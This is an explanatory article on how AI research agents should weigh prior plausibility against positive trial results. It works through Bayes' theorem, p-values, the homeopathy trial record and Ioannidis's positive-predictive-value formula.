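# How much weight research agents should give prior plausibility against new positive evidence

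## What does it mean to weigh prior plausibility against new evidence?

Prior plausibility is how probable a claim seems given background knowledge, before considering new evidence for it. Weighing it against new evidence means deciding how far that evidence should change the judgement. The philosopher David Hume took up this problem in his 1748 essay on miracles, and doctors still argue over it when a treatment with no credible mechanism does well in a trial. Homeopathy is the best-known case. Research agents, AI systems that gather, analyse or judge evidence over several steps to answer a question, now face the same problem. They can fail by believing whatever their documents report (uncritical acceptance) or by rejecting a claim more firmly than its prior plausibility and the evidence together warrant (overconfident dismissal).

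### One positive trial and no known mechanism

Suppose someone asks a research agent whether retroactive prayer helps patients with a bloodstream infection. The agent finds a single randomised trial, with 3,393 patients. *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes in patients* (Leibovici, 2001) reported that the patients prayed for left hospital sooner and had shorter fevers. The prayer was said in July 2000, for people whose infections the hospital had detected between 1990 and 1996. The agent knows of no way in which such a prayer could work.

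In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to either the treatment or a comparison group, then compare how the groups fare. Chance assignment stops anyone from steering healthier patients into one group, and it tends to balance the groups even on characteristics nobody has thought to measure. The comparison group often receives a placebo, an inert imitation such as a sugar pill, so that patients and staff cannot tell who is getting the real treatment, a practice called blinding. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) trace blinding to Benjamin Franklin, who exposed mesmerism, a popular healing technique of the time, as a sham by blindfolding people so that they did not know when he was applying it.

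One simple but serious answer is to trust the trial. *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence-based medicine era* describes the evidence-based medicine movement as holding that doctors should judge treatments by what happens to patients, not by theories of how the treatments work. At the extreme, it matters only whether a treatment works, not how or why.

That policy gives an absurd result when applied to Leibovici's trial. The patients had recovered or died years before they were randomly assigned to groups, so any difference between the groups was luck. Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Divine intervention?*, point out that the trial appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, a medical journal that traditionally fills that issue with jokes. Yet the trial was randomised and double-blind, and Leibovici recommended in the abstract that the prayer be considered for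 clinical use.

Consulting a systematic review instead of the single trial would not have helped the agent. In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question by a documented method, screen the studies against fixed criteria and judge each one's risk of bias. If the studies are similar enough, they also pool the results, which is called meta-analysis. The Cochrane network, whose reviews doctors widely rely on, reviewed ten prayer trials and included Leibovici's as ordinary evidence. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, Leibovici's trial supplied 75% of the weight in the pooled result on deaths, which favoured prayer, and the reviewers did not mention that the random assignment came after the outcomes.

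The other simple answer is to trust the background knowledge and set the trial aside. This gives the right verdict on retroactive prayer, but as a general rule it would have rejected some useful medicine. Lithium entered modern psychiatry in 1949 and, according to *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, all major guidelines now recommend it as the first choice for preventing relapses in mood disorders, though nobody has fully explained how it works. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, disputes that special status but still counts lithium among the useful first-line treatments. He also notes that the uric acid theory that led the psychiatrist John Cade to try it was completely false. The US Food and Drug Administration can also approve a drug without a known mechanism, as *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* explains with the example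 of the diabetes drug metformin.

A more recent case began, like the agent's, with one trial. Drug companies developed SGLT2 inhibitors to lower blood sugar in diabetes. In 2015 a trial called EMPA-REG OUTCOME found that one of them, empagliflozin, also reduced cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions for heart failure. *SGLT2 Inhibition in Heart Failure* observes that the benefit seemed not to depend on patients' initial blood-sugar levels, which suggested some other mechanism. *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure* describes two later trials that enrolled patients with heart failure, whether or not they had diabetes. Each found a reduction of about 25% in its main outcome, a combination of cardiovascular death and worsening heart failure. An agent that dismissed the 2015 result because lower blood sugar did not explain it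 would have been wrong.

### What a p-value and a trial's power measure

Leibovici reported p-values of 0.01 for length of stay, 0.04 for fever and 0.4 for deaths. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, which is usually that the treatment makes no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant, and loosely "positive", when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) that the calculation also assumes everything else in the statistical model, including that nobody broke the protocol or chose to present the result because its p-value was small. A small p-value therefore means that the data would be unusual if all these assumptions held, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong, if any is.

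A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the study's if the remedy does nothing. Because the calculation assumes that the remedy does nothing, the result can't also be the probability that this assumption is true. If it were, Leibovici's p-value of 0.01 would mean that prayer is 99% likely to act backwards in time.

The mistake is common even among specialists. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the mistake among students, clinicians and researchers. One of those studies asked whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it shows how probable the hypothesis is. Only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists answered both questions correctly.

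Power is the probability that a trial will reach significance if the treatment has an effect of a stated size. Trial designers commonly aim to enroll enough patients for 80% or 90% power, which requires an enormous trial when the effect is very small. The 5% significance threshold controls how often a treatment with no effect passes the test.

### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining a prior probability with evidence. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

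**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The posterior is the probability of the claim given the evidence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior equals the probability of the evidence given the claim, times the prior, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing this expression by the same one for the claim's negation cancels the overall probability of the evidence, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

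*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) shows that when an agent knows only that a trial came out significant, the likelihood ratio is the trial's power divided by its significance threshold. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The same ratio can produce very different posterior probabilities, depending on the prior probability.

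| Prior probability | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 16 : 1 | 94% |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | 16 : 9 | 64% |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | 16 : 99 | 14% |
| One in a million | 1 : 999,999 | 16 : 999,999 | about 1 in 62,500 |

Someone who trusts the trial regardless of the claim ignores the prior, which amounts to assuming that every claim started at even odds. Someone who trusts only background knowledge ignores the evidence, which amounts to treating every likelihood ratio as 1. Enough evidence can overcome even a very low prior, unless it is exactly zero. For example, five independent trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, multiply the odds by 16⁵, or 1,048,576, which brings a one-in-a-million claim to roughly even odds (provided the trials share no flaw).

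Once the prior and the likelihood ratio are fixed, arithmetic determines how much weight each gets. A prior of 1% and a ratio of 16 give a probability of about 14%, so a person who accepts both numbers makes an arithmetical error by concluding that the remedy probably works or by leaving the probability at 1%. Disputes are therefore about the two numbers themselves. Bayarri and colleagues count it as an advantage of the odds form that it keeps them separate, because people can differ greatly about the prior and still agree on what the experiment contributed.

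The likelihood ratio is hard to pin down and can be well below 16. It is only 5 when power is 25%. Careless conduct also lowers it. Hopewell and colleagues give the example of researchers who analyse accumulating data five times, using a significance threshold of 0.05 each time, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 19%. If power stayed at 80%, the ratio would drop to about 4.

The exact p-value also matters, because a result just under 0.05 is much weaker evidence than the average significant result. Bayarri and colleagues use an upper limit on the likelihood ratio for a given p-value, 1 / (−e · p · ln p), which holds under reasonable assumptions. The limit is about 2.5 for p = 0.05 and about 8 for p = 0.01, and it reaches 16 only when p falls to roughly 0.004. A claim that starts at 10% rises to 64% if we know only that the result is significant, but to little more than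 20% at best if we know the p-value is exactly 0.05.

There is no comparable formula for the prior. Jørgensen and colleagues compare a trial of prayer or homeopathy with a trial of a new anti-inflammatory drug that resembles existing effective drugs and has worked in animals. The same significant result is less convincing in the first trial because the prior is lower. They attribute the low prior for prayer to three assumptions: that a god exists, that prayer can reach this god, and that the god responds by changing what would otherwise have happened. They don't assign probabilities to these assumptions, but as a hypothetical example, a claim that needs three independent assumptions, each with a probability of one in a hundred, has a prior of one in a million. Leibovici later drew a similar conclusion about his own trial, writing that when the pre-trial probability is infinitesimally low,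 the results "will not really change it", and that nobody should run such a trial.

### Contradicted claims and unfamiliar ones

"I know of no way in which this could work" can describe two situations. In one, well-tested knowledge rules the claim out, or nearly so. In the other, nobody has yet looked, or nobody has understood what they saw. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) argues that people who repeat Carl Sagan's maxim about extraordinary claims keep confusing the two. Deming cites Hume's example of a miracle, a piece of lead that hangs in the air when released. That claim is extraordinary because people have watched lead fall innumerable times. A heavier-than-air flying machine was merely new, and the stones people had seen fall were poor evidence against it because stones have neither wings nor engines.

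Epidemiologists draw a similar distinction between "plausibility" and "coherence", two of the considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed for judging whether an association is causal. According to *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, results are plausible if one can imagine a mechanism that would have produced them, and coherent if they fit established theory, assuming that theory is correct. Lithium had no sound mechanism behind it in 1949, but no established theory implied that it could not affect mood. Retroactive prayer fails on coherence because it requires a cause to act on past events.

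But Deming takes the distinction too far. He holds that contrary evidence counts only when it comes from identical circumstances. If a cold-fusion apparatus has failed a thousand times and then produces heat after an experimenter changes one parameter, he would count one positive result and no negative ones. No two experiments are identical in every respect, so under this rule hardly any claim would ever count as contradicted. A thousand failures with very similar equipment should still lower the prior, though by less the more the new equipment differs in ways that matter. The prior for an unfamiliar claim also depends partly on how often claims of its kind turn out to be true, so it should not default to 50%.

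Established knowledge can be mistaken. Deming gives two examples. Newtonian mechanics was accepted as an accurate description of nature for two centuries, until physicists found that it breaks down at very high speeds. The other example is a person who has spent a lifetime in the tropics and believes solid water is impossible. The second is the more useful warning here, because that person's experience is extensive and consistent but doesn't include freezing temperatures.

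### Where a research agent's prior sits

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a system driven by a large language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The best-known commercial examples, such as OpenAI Deep Research, answer questions from published sources. They follow a loop that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarises as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise. The simplest agent has three actions, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists as searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. Deciding to stop involves a prior, because an agent that stops searching after finding one positive trial has in effect treated the claim as likely enough beforehand for one trial to settle it.

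That prior is part of the model's stored knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can state without consulting a document. Researchers also call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The other source is the documents that a user supplies or the agent retrieves. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two sources give different answers. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to answer a question about France after reading that France's capital is London.

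An agent has no stored table of priors to look up, so researchers have to elicit its beliefs by asking questions. In controlled experiments, *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) first establishes a model's beliefs on questions it can answer without tools, then supplies passages that contradict them. The comparison condition uses the same question and the same number of passages, but without the conflict. These questions have known answers. For an untested remedy, the model may have no settled belief to elicit, and its failure to produce a mechanism could mean either that its training data held strong evidence against one or that they held nothing on the subject. For example, the training data of a model whose training ended in 2014 would have described SGLT2 inhibitors as drugs for lowering blood sugar, and nothing in the data about them would have ruled out a benefit for the heart.

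## Should a positive trial of an implausible therapy change belief?

Homeopathy is a harder test than retroactive prayer, which almost nobody defends. Researchers have run more than a hundred placebo-controlled trials of homeopathy, the pooled results have sometimes favoured it, and doctors on both sides of the argument appeal to Bayes' theorem.

Homeopaths and their critics disagree about only one part of homeopathic treatment. Critics accept that patients may feel better after a long, sympathetic consultation, or because they expect a pill to help. Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, calls the disputed part the "quasi-pharmacological component". This is the active ingredient that homeopaths attribute to the pill, though in an unusual sense of "active ingredient". A placebo-controlled trial isolates this component because both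 groups get the same care and the same-looking pill.

### What a 30C remedy contains

Samuel Hahnemann devised homeopathy about two centuries ago on two principles. The first, "like cures like," is that a substance that causes certain symptoms in healthy people will treat those symptoms in the sick. The second is that diluting a remedy makes it stronger, provided the maker shakes it vigorously at each step.

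A typical strength for a homeopathic remedy is 30C. The maker dilutes the substance to one part in a hundred, then dilutes the result in the same way, for thirty dilutions in all. The total dilution is 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰. A litre of starting solution at one mole per litre contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules of the substance (Avogadro's number). After twelve dilutions, a litre contains 0.6 of a molecule on average. After thirty, one would need more than a trillion times the Earth's volume of liquid to expect a single molecule. Homeopaths call remedies at such dilutions "ultramolecular".

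A 30C pill therefore has the same chemical composition as the placebo. Some homeopaths propose that water retains a memory of what was once dissolved in it. In *Debating Homeopathy Part I* (2013), the neurologist Steven Novella writes that this memory would also have to pass into a sugar pill, survive when the water evaporates, last on the shelf, withstand digestion, travel through the blood to the right tissue and have an effect there. The claim conflicts with well-tested chemistry and physics, so it is much less plausible than lithium treatment was in 1949, when doctors just didn't know how it could work.

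This objection does not apply to lower dilutions, which still contain some of the original substance. Novella argues that there is no reason to expect the substances chosen for those remedies to help at any dose.

### The trial record

In 1997 Klaus Linde and colleagues pooled 89 trials and reported an odds ratio of 2.45 in favour of homeopathy. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Later researchers inverted the ratio so that values below 1 favour the treatment, which makes Linde's result 0.41. Chance is not a credible explanation for a result this far from 1, which leaves a real effect or bias in the trials. Linde's team concluded that placebo effects could not account for all of the benefit, but found too little evidence that homeopathy worked for any single condition. *Homeopathy* (2013), a review of such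 meta-analyses, notes that the benefit tended to be smaller in the highest-quality studies.

In 2005 Shang and colleagues tested the bias explanation in *The Lancet*. They matched each of 110 homeopathy trials with a randomly selected trial of conventional medicine for the same disorder and type of outcome. In both groups, the smaller and lower-quality trials showed larger benefits. Selective publication can produce this pattern because a small trial needs a large difference to reach significance. If disappointing results go unpublished, the small trials that appear in print exaggerate the benefit. Shang's team then looked only at the large, higher-quality trials, eight of homeopathy and six of conventional medicine. The conventional treatments still had a clear effect and homeopathy did not.

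| Trials pooled | Year of analysis | Odds ratio (below 1 favours the treatment) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 homeopathy trials | 1997 | 0.41 | 0.34–0.49 |
| The 26 of good quality | 1997 | 0.60 | 0.48–0.75 |
| 8 large, higher-quality homeopathy trials | 2005 | 0.88 | 0.65–1.19 |
| 6 large, higher-quality conventional trials | 2005 | 0.58 | 0.39–0.85 |
| All 21 higher-quality homeopathy trials | 2008 | 0.76 | 0.59–0.99 |
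| The 14 with ultramolecular dilutions | 2008 | 0.89 | 0.71–1.13 |
| The 6 with lower dilutions | 2008 | 0.34 | 0.16–0.74 |

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, and a result is significant at the 5% level when the interval excludes 1.

*The conclusions on the effectiveness of homeopathy highly depend on the set* (Lüdtke and Rutten, 2008) is the source of the 2008 figures. Lüdtke worked for a foundation that funds homeopathy research, and Rutten is a homeopathic doctor. They re-analysed the 21 higher-quality trials from which Shang's team had picked eight. Shang's team had in effect set the threshold for a large trial at 98 patients, and Lüdtke and Rutten object that other thresholds would have been just as valid. With one exception, the pooled result was significant whenever they included 14 or more trials. Shang's result also depended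 heavily on a trial of arnica for muscle soreness in 400 long-distance runners, in which the placebo group did better. Without that trial, the ratio for the other seven was 0.80, which was still not significant.

The positive result is fragile too. The p-value for all 21 trials was 0.039, and removing any one of ten trials raises it above 0.05. One of those ten had only 36 patients.

Lüdtke and Rutten concede that the choice of trials matters much less to a Bayesian, because the odds ratio changed little even though the p-value crossed the significance threshold. They write that, from this point of view, their figures mainly confirm Shang's. The upper limit that Bayarri and colleagues use for the likelihood ratio supports them. For p = 0.039, the ratio is at most about 3, which would raise a prior of 1% to just under 3%. An agent that reports "significant" or "not significant" would give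 opposite answers depending on which analysis it retrieved, even though the evidence differs only slightly.

The split by dilution is more informative. Homeopathic theory predicts that the ultramolecular remedies should be stronger, but only the trials of lower dilutions showed a significant benefit. That fits chemistry better than homeopathy, although the evidence for the lower dilutions is also weak. Those six trials averaged 65 patients each, and when Lüdtke and Rutten adjusted for the tendency of small trials to show larger effects, the ratio weakened to 0.66, with an interval that included 1.

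Secondhand accounts of the re-analysis went further than the paper. A 2008 news item on Medical Xpress states that homeopathy is probably effective for allergies, upper respiratory infections and flu. Lüdtke and Rutten write that their results do not prove that homeopathy beats placebo, nor do they prove the opposite.

A 2014 review of individualised homeopathy, in which the practitioner chooses a remedy for each patient, called for caution because the quality of the evidence was low or unclear. In a press release, the British Homeopathic Association presented the review as the first of its type with evidence that such remedies may have specific effects. *Proof of concept that homeopathic medicines have clinical treatment effects* (Ernst, 2014) quotes both. Edzard Ernst, the first professor of complementary medicine in the United Kingdom, has reviewed such therapies since 1993. In March 2026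 he said that, across alternative medicine, small trials occasionally give marginally positive results that fail to replicate, and reviews of rigorous studies usually come out null or inconclusive.

### The case for counting plausibility

Evidence-based medicine ranks randomised trials far above reasoning from basic science. A group of doctors who write for the website Science-Based Medicine argue that this ranking fails for treatments like homeopathy. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon, relays one explanation, which is that the founders of evidence-based medicine assumed a treatment would show promise in laboratory and animal studies before anyone ran a large trial of it. If that were always true, every treatment on trial would have a reasonable prior, and readers could ignore the prior when judging the results. Homeopathy reached the trial stage without passing those earlier tests.

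In 2010 the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee agreed that homeopathic dilutions were scientifically implausible, and it quoted a pharmacologist's view that homeopathy, if it worked, would overturn chemistry and physics. Yet the committee gave this implausibility no weight when it judged whether homeopathy works. Turner calls this inconsistent. If the committee was right about the chemistry, it ignored strong evidence against an effect.

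Turner also corrects the critics, who often write that homeopathy "cannot" work. A very implausible mechanism makes an effect very unlikely but not impossible, so the prior should be tiny rather than zero.

Kimball Atwood, another doctor in the group, wrote a long series on prior probability for Science-Based Medicine. He argues that doctors already let opinion shape how they read trials, and that stating a prior makes that opinion explicit so others can challenge it. One reader worried that a sceptic could assign a tiny prior to any treatment that sounded stupid and then dismiss study after study. Atwood replied that this would violate Bayesian reasoning, because each study that favours the new hypothesis has to raise its probability. He quotes the statisticians O'Hagan and Luce, "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior", meaning that the updated probability becomes the starting point for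 judging the next study.

Gorski says what he would require for homeopathy: supporting evidence of the same order of magnitude, in quantity and quality, as the evidence that it can't work. A remedy that reproducibly cured metastatic pancreatic cancer would make him start to rethink. Novella sets out four conditions, which a body of evidence has to meet all at once:

1. The studies are rigorous, properly blinded and large enough.
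2. The results are statistically significant.
3. The effect is big enough to stand out clearly from the noise and, in medicine, to matter to patients.
4. Independent researchers get the same effect whenever they repeat the experiment.

Novella applies these conditions to every scientific claim, plausible or not, and says that no evidence for homeopathy has met all four together. They are sensible because each makes a positive result harder to explain without a real effect. Independent replication, for instance, rules out a mistake specific to one laboratory.

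He then adds that we should be more "nitpicky" in applying them when a claim is less plausible. A reader commenting on his post objected that the rules for judging the quality of data should not depend on what the data imply. I think the objection is partly right. It makes sense to look harder for flaws in a surprising study, because a flaw is a likely explanation for the surprise. But if a reviewer marks down an unblinded assessment in a homeopathy trial and overlooks the same fault in a drug trial, the reviewer counts the therapy's implausibility twice, in the prior and again in the likelihood ratio. The reviewer can then dismiss the therapy too confidently while appearing only to criticise the trial's methods.

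### "Plausibility bias" and the call for one standard

In *Plausibility and evidence*, Rutten, Mathie, Fisher and colleagues (2013) call this kind of double standard "plausibility bias". They describe themselves as homeopathic physicians and researchers who do not reject the scientific outlook. They think critics disbelieve homeopathy because they can't conceive of a mechanism, and that this disbelief stops the critics from assessing the clinical evidence fairly.

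Peter Fisher, the clinical director of a London hospital that offered homeopathy, compared it with antibiotics, which many doctors prescribe for upper respiratory infections although most of these infections are viral and trials show little benefit. He argued that doctors overrate antibiotics because they know how antibiotics work, and underrate trials of homeopathy for the same infections because they know of no mechanism for it (quoted by Gorski in Respectful Insolence's *Homeopathy and "plausibility bias" versus science*, 2011). Fisher and his co-authors therefore want scientists to demand "the same level of supporting clinical trial evidence" for all new developments (quoted in Quackometer's *Dr Peter Fisher and "Plausibility Bias"*).

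Fisher has a point about antibiotics. A known mechanism justifies a high prior, but good trials that find little benefit should lower it, and a doctor who keeps prescribing anyway is ignoring the evidence. Gorski also deplores the overprescribing, but he replies that the solution is to prescribe fewer antibiotics, and that bad practice with one treatment is not evidence that another works.

Rutten and colleagues do not ask anyone to discard priors. They borrow the philosopher Susan Haack's comparison of scientific knowledge to a crossword. Confidence in an entry depends on its clue, whether it fits the entries that cross it, how secure those entries are and how much of the puzzle is complete. For homeopathy, the main entry is whether it works, and the crossing entries concern how it could. Gorski accepts the analogy but draws the opposite conclusion, because many of the crossing entries are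 filled in from chemistry, physics and biology, and homeopathy fits none of them.

The two sides disagree about the prior itself. In passages that Gorski reproduces, Rutten and colleagues base theirs on substances whose effects reverse at low doses, laboratory experiments with high dilutions, and patients who improved after homeopathy was added to treatment that had failed. None of this raises the prior for a 30C remedy much. A low-dose effect requires some dose, and a 30C pill contains none. A meta-analysis of 67 laboratory experiments found high-potency effects in nearly three quarters of the replicated studies but, as Rutten and colleagues acknowledge, no positive result that all investigators could reproduce. Clinical experience has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the remedy from the natural course of an illness or the effect of the doctor's attention.

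Rutten had already made a more radical argument in *How can we change beliefs?* (2008). He accepts that trials update beliefs as Bayes' theorem describes. But he holds that a trial can't overturn existing beliefs, because it can count only against the placebo explanation and can't show which mechanism is responsible. He adds that the first prior in this debate is a paradigm the parties don't share, so they can't update together.

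Lithium is a counterexample to Rutten's point about mechanisms, since doctors came to accept that it works without a full explanation of how. Trials can raise the probability that some mechanism exists without identifying it. The arithmetic doesn't support his point about paradigms either. Suppose an enthusiast starts at 50% and a sceptic at one in a million, and both accept a likelihood ratio of 16 for each positive trial. Ten independent positive trials multiply each person's odds by about a trillion, leaving both more than 99.999% sure. Atwood also says that beliefs converge, provided everyone agrees the data are credible. That condition fails in the homeopathy debate, where the parties start far apart but stay apart because they also disagree about how much each trial is worth.

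### The mirror image

The Dutch epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke stated the sceptical position in *The Lancet* in 1997: a randomised trial of "infinite dilutions" against plain solvent is a game of chance between two placebos (quoted in Dresden, 2021, *Een decennium discussie over hinderlijke verontreiniging*). If apparently solid trials can favour one placebo over another, defenders of conventional medicine need to explain why anyone should trust the same kind of trial when it favours a drug.

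In *Alternative medicine*, Vandenbroucke and De Craen (2001) treat homeopathy as a "mirror image" of conventional medicine. Doctors reject seemingly solid evidence for homeopathy because it is incompatible with theory. With conventional treatments too, they sometimes discard a theory because of new facts and sometimes cling to it despite the facts. If this were simply irrational, the same criticism would apply to much of accepted medicine. Vandenbroucke and De Craen conclude that such reasoning can be rational if doctors admit the subjective element in their judgement. Like Rutten and colleagues, they cite Haack's crossword and Bayesian reasoning, and they think that argument and counterargument limit the subjectivity.

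Critics of homeopathy trials would forgive some of the same faults in a trial of a plausible drug, so they can't honestly claim to reject the homeopathy trials on methods alone. But this doesn't show that their conclusion is wrong, so it helps advocates of homeopathy less than they might hope.

Shang's analysis partly answers the worry about conventional drugs. It applied the same size and quality criteria to both kinds of trial, and the conventional treatments still had an odds ratio of 0.58, with a confidence interval well below 1. The answer is only partial because so few trials remained. Medical Xpress also reports the fair criticism that the original 110 pairs of trials were matched, but the eight homeopathy trials and six conventional trials left in the final analysis were not.

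### The same likelihood ratio, different posteriors

The demand for one standard is correct if it means that trials with the same design, conduct and result should have the same likelihood ratio, whatever the treatment. But it could also mean that the same trial result should make every claim equally believable, which would require every claim to start with the same prior.

In an example from Quackometer, a five-year-old runs in to report a dog in the garden, where a bush is shaking, and the parent goes out half expecting a dog. On another day the child reports a tiger and the bush shakes in the same way, but the parent, who lives in southern England, doesn't call the police. The evidence is the same on both days, and the parent judges it by the same standard.

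A significant result with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the probability that a new anti-inflammatory drug works from 10% to 64%. The same result raises a sceptic's probability that a 30C homeopathic remedy works from one in a million to only about 1 in 62,500. Both trials multiply the prior odds by 16, so the remedy's trial has as much influence as the drug's.

An agent that left the remedy's probability at one in a million after a positive trial would still be making a mistake, one too small to notice at first but larger with each new positive trial. Gorski suggests, half-jokingly, that the odds of homeopathy's dilution principle being true are about 1 in 10⁶⁰, to match the dilution of a 30C remedy. Even with that prior, fifty independent and flawless positive trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, would bring the claim to roughly even odds. An agent that dismissed each trial because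 the prior was so low would miss how strong the combined evidence had become.

The same standard applies to null trials. With 80% power, a trial of a working treatment misses significance 20% of the time, while a trial of an inert one does so 95% of the time. A non-significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, which divides the odds that the treatment works by nearly 5. Support builds up much more slowly from a mix of positive and null trials, as in homeopathy's record, than from the positive trials alone.

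### Belief and funding are separate questions

Reading a finished trial takes almost no time or money, so low prior plausibility is no reason to skip it. Running a new trial uses money, researchers' time and willing patients, so it needs its own justification.

Gorski and Novella argued against running trials of highly implausible treatments in a 2014 paper, *Clinical trials of integrative medicine: testing whether magic works?*. Novella summarised the argument in *Researching Magic* (2014), a post for the New England Skeptical Society. He places treatments on a scale of plausibility. A treatment for multiple sclerosis based on the idea that blocked veins cause the disease is relatively implausible, because decades of research point to an autoimmune disorder, and homeopathy's plausibility is close to zero. The lower a treatment's plausibility, the smaller the chance of finding that it works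 and the greater the share of positive results that are false. A false positive in a small preliminary study then leads to larger studies, and it can take 10 to 20 years to settle whether the treatment works. In the meantime, people who sell the treatment cite the research as a sign that it is legitimate.

The argument is strong for ultramolecular remedies. A trial is worth paying for when its result could change what somebody does. For the anti-inflammatory drug, a positive result raises the probability from 10% to 64% and a null result lowers it to about 2%, which could easily lead to different decisions. For the 30C remedy, a sceptic who starts at one in a million would refuse to prescribe it after either result. A trial could still matter to people who start at 50%, since a null result should lower their estimate to about 17%, though Novella doubts that negative trials change the minds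 of committed proponents. Whether their prior should count when public money is at stake is a separate dispute.

Atwood adds an ethical objection. He describes an uncontrolled trial in which homeopaths treated 24 children, aged 8 months to 6 years, for acute ear infections. Sixteen had persistent or recurrent symptoms, some for weeks, and none received a prescription for pain or fever medicine. When Atwood explained homeopathy to a friend who headed a hospital paediatrics department, the friend agreed that it was highly implausible but asked whether the study shouldn't be allowed precisely because homeopathy was unproven. But "unproven" covers both treatments that might work and treatments that almost certainly don't, and only the chance of a real benefit can justify the risk to a child.

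Ernst has moved towards this view. In an earlier reply, which Atwood quotes, he wrote that plausibility had become "less and less important" in evidence-based medicine, whose aim was to establish whether a treatment works. In his March 2026 post, Ernst accepts that a rule against testing anything implausible would make science too conservative, and he cites aspirin, which doctors showed to be useful before they fully understood how it works. But he now wants stronger evidence for less plausible claims. He would test a highly improbable treatment in people only after it had produced compelling and reproducible effects in the laboratory.

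Ernst writes that when the prior is exceedingly low, the probability of a positive result from a rigorous trial approaches zero, but this holds only for true positives. At the 5% threshold, a flawless trial of an inert pill still has a one in twenty chance of producing a significant result. An agent that expected honest trials of homeopathy never to produce positive results would take each one as evidence of misconduct or, worse, as evidence that homeopathy works.

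Ernst's proposal has unexpected support from Fisher and his colleagues. In a passage that Respectful Insolence quotes, they call a clinical trial a clumsy and expensive way to find out whether ultra-diluted medicines have physiological effects, and they say that biological models would answer the question much better. They wanted to fund a large trial in general practice of whether homeopathy leads doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics for ear and other respiratory infections. Gorski objects that such trials are unblinded and can't establish that a treatment works. He is right about the pill itself, but a health service might still want to know whether offering it cuts antibiotic use, which it could do even if the pill is only sugar. An agent that retrieved a positive result from such a trial should record it as evidence about prescribing and barely change its estimate of whether the dilutions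 have physiological effects.

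## How often are positive results false when few tested claims are true?

Novella warned that the less plausible a treatment is, the larger the share of its positive results that are false. For example, suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 10 are true, in studies with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. The studies would detect 8 of the true claims, but they would also give significant results for 5% of the 990 false ones, or about 50. Of the roughly 58 positive results, about 86% would be false.

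This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), a term from diagnostic testing, where it means the share of people with a positive test who have the disease. Nobody in the example cheated or made a mistake. The share of significant results that are false depends on the base rate (the share of tested claims that are true) as well as the 5% threshold. Marginal Revolution's *Why Most Published Research Findings are False* (2005) starts from a base rate of 200 in 1,000 instead. With the same power and threshold, this gives 160 true positives and 40 false ones, for a PPV of 80%.

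The 14% matches the earlier result from Bayes' theorem for a prior of 1%. An agent that knows only which field a claim comes from can therefore use the field's base rate as its prior.

### Ioannidis's formula and the bias term

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this argument famous. He writes R for the ratio of true to false claims among those that a field tests, α for the significance threshold and β for the probability that a study misses a true effect, so power is 1 − β. For each false claim tested, the field produces α false positives and (1 − β)R true ones:

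**PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)**

In the example, R is 10/990, and the formula gives 0.0081 / 0.0581, or 14%. A positive result is more likely true than false when (1 − β)R is greater than α. At a 5% threshold, that requires a base rate above about 6% with 80% power and above 20% with 20% power.

Ioannidis then adds bias, u, which is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. They might drop inconvenient patients, switch to a different outcome or publish only the subgroup that worked. Poor design and fraud count too. With u = 0.1, bias rescues 0.2 of the 2 true claims that the studies missed. It also turns about 94 of the 940 correct negatives into false positives. The totals are now 8.2 true positives and about 144 false ones, so the PPV drops from 14% to about 5%. In symbols:

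**PPV = ((1 − β)R + uβR) / ((1 − β)R + uβR + α + u(1 − α))**

Ioannidis applied the formula to several kinds of research, using values of R, power and u that he considered typical. The last column below shows the results with u set to zero.

| Type of study | True : false claims | Power | Bias (u) | PPV | PPV without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, well-run randomised trial | 1 : 1 | 80% | 0.10 | 85% | 94% |
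| Meta-analysis of good trials | 2 : 1 | 95% | 0.30 | 85% | 97% |
| Meta-analysis of small, inconclusive trials | 1 : 3 | 80% | 0.40 | 41% | 84% |
| Small early-phase trial, well run | 1 : 5 | 20% | 0.20 | 23% | 44% |
| Large exploratory epidemiological study | 1 : 10 | 80% | 0.30 | 20% | 62% |
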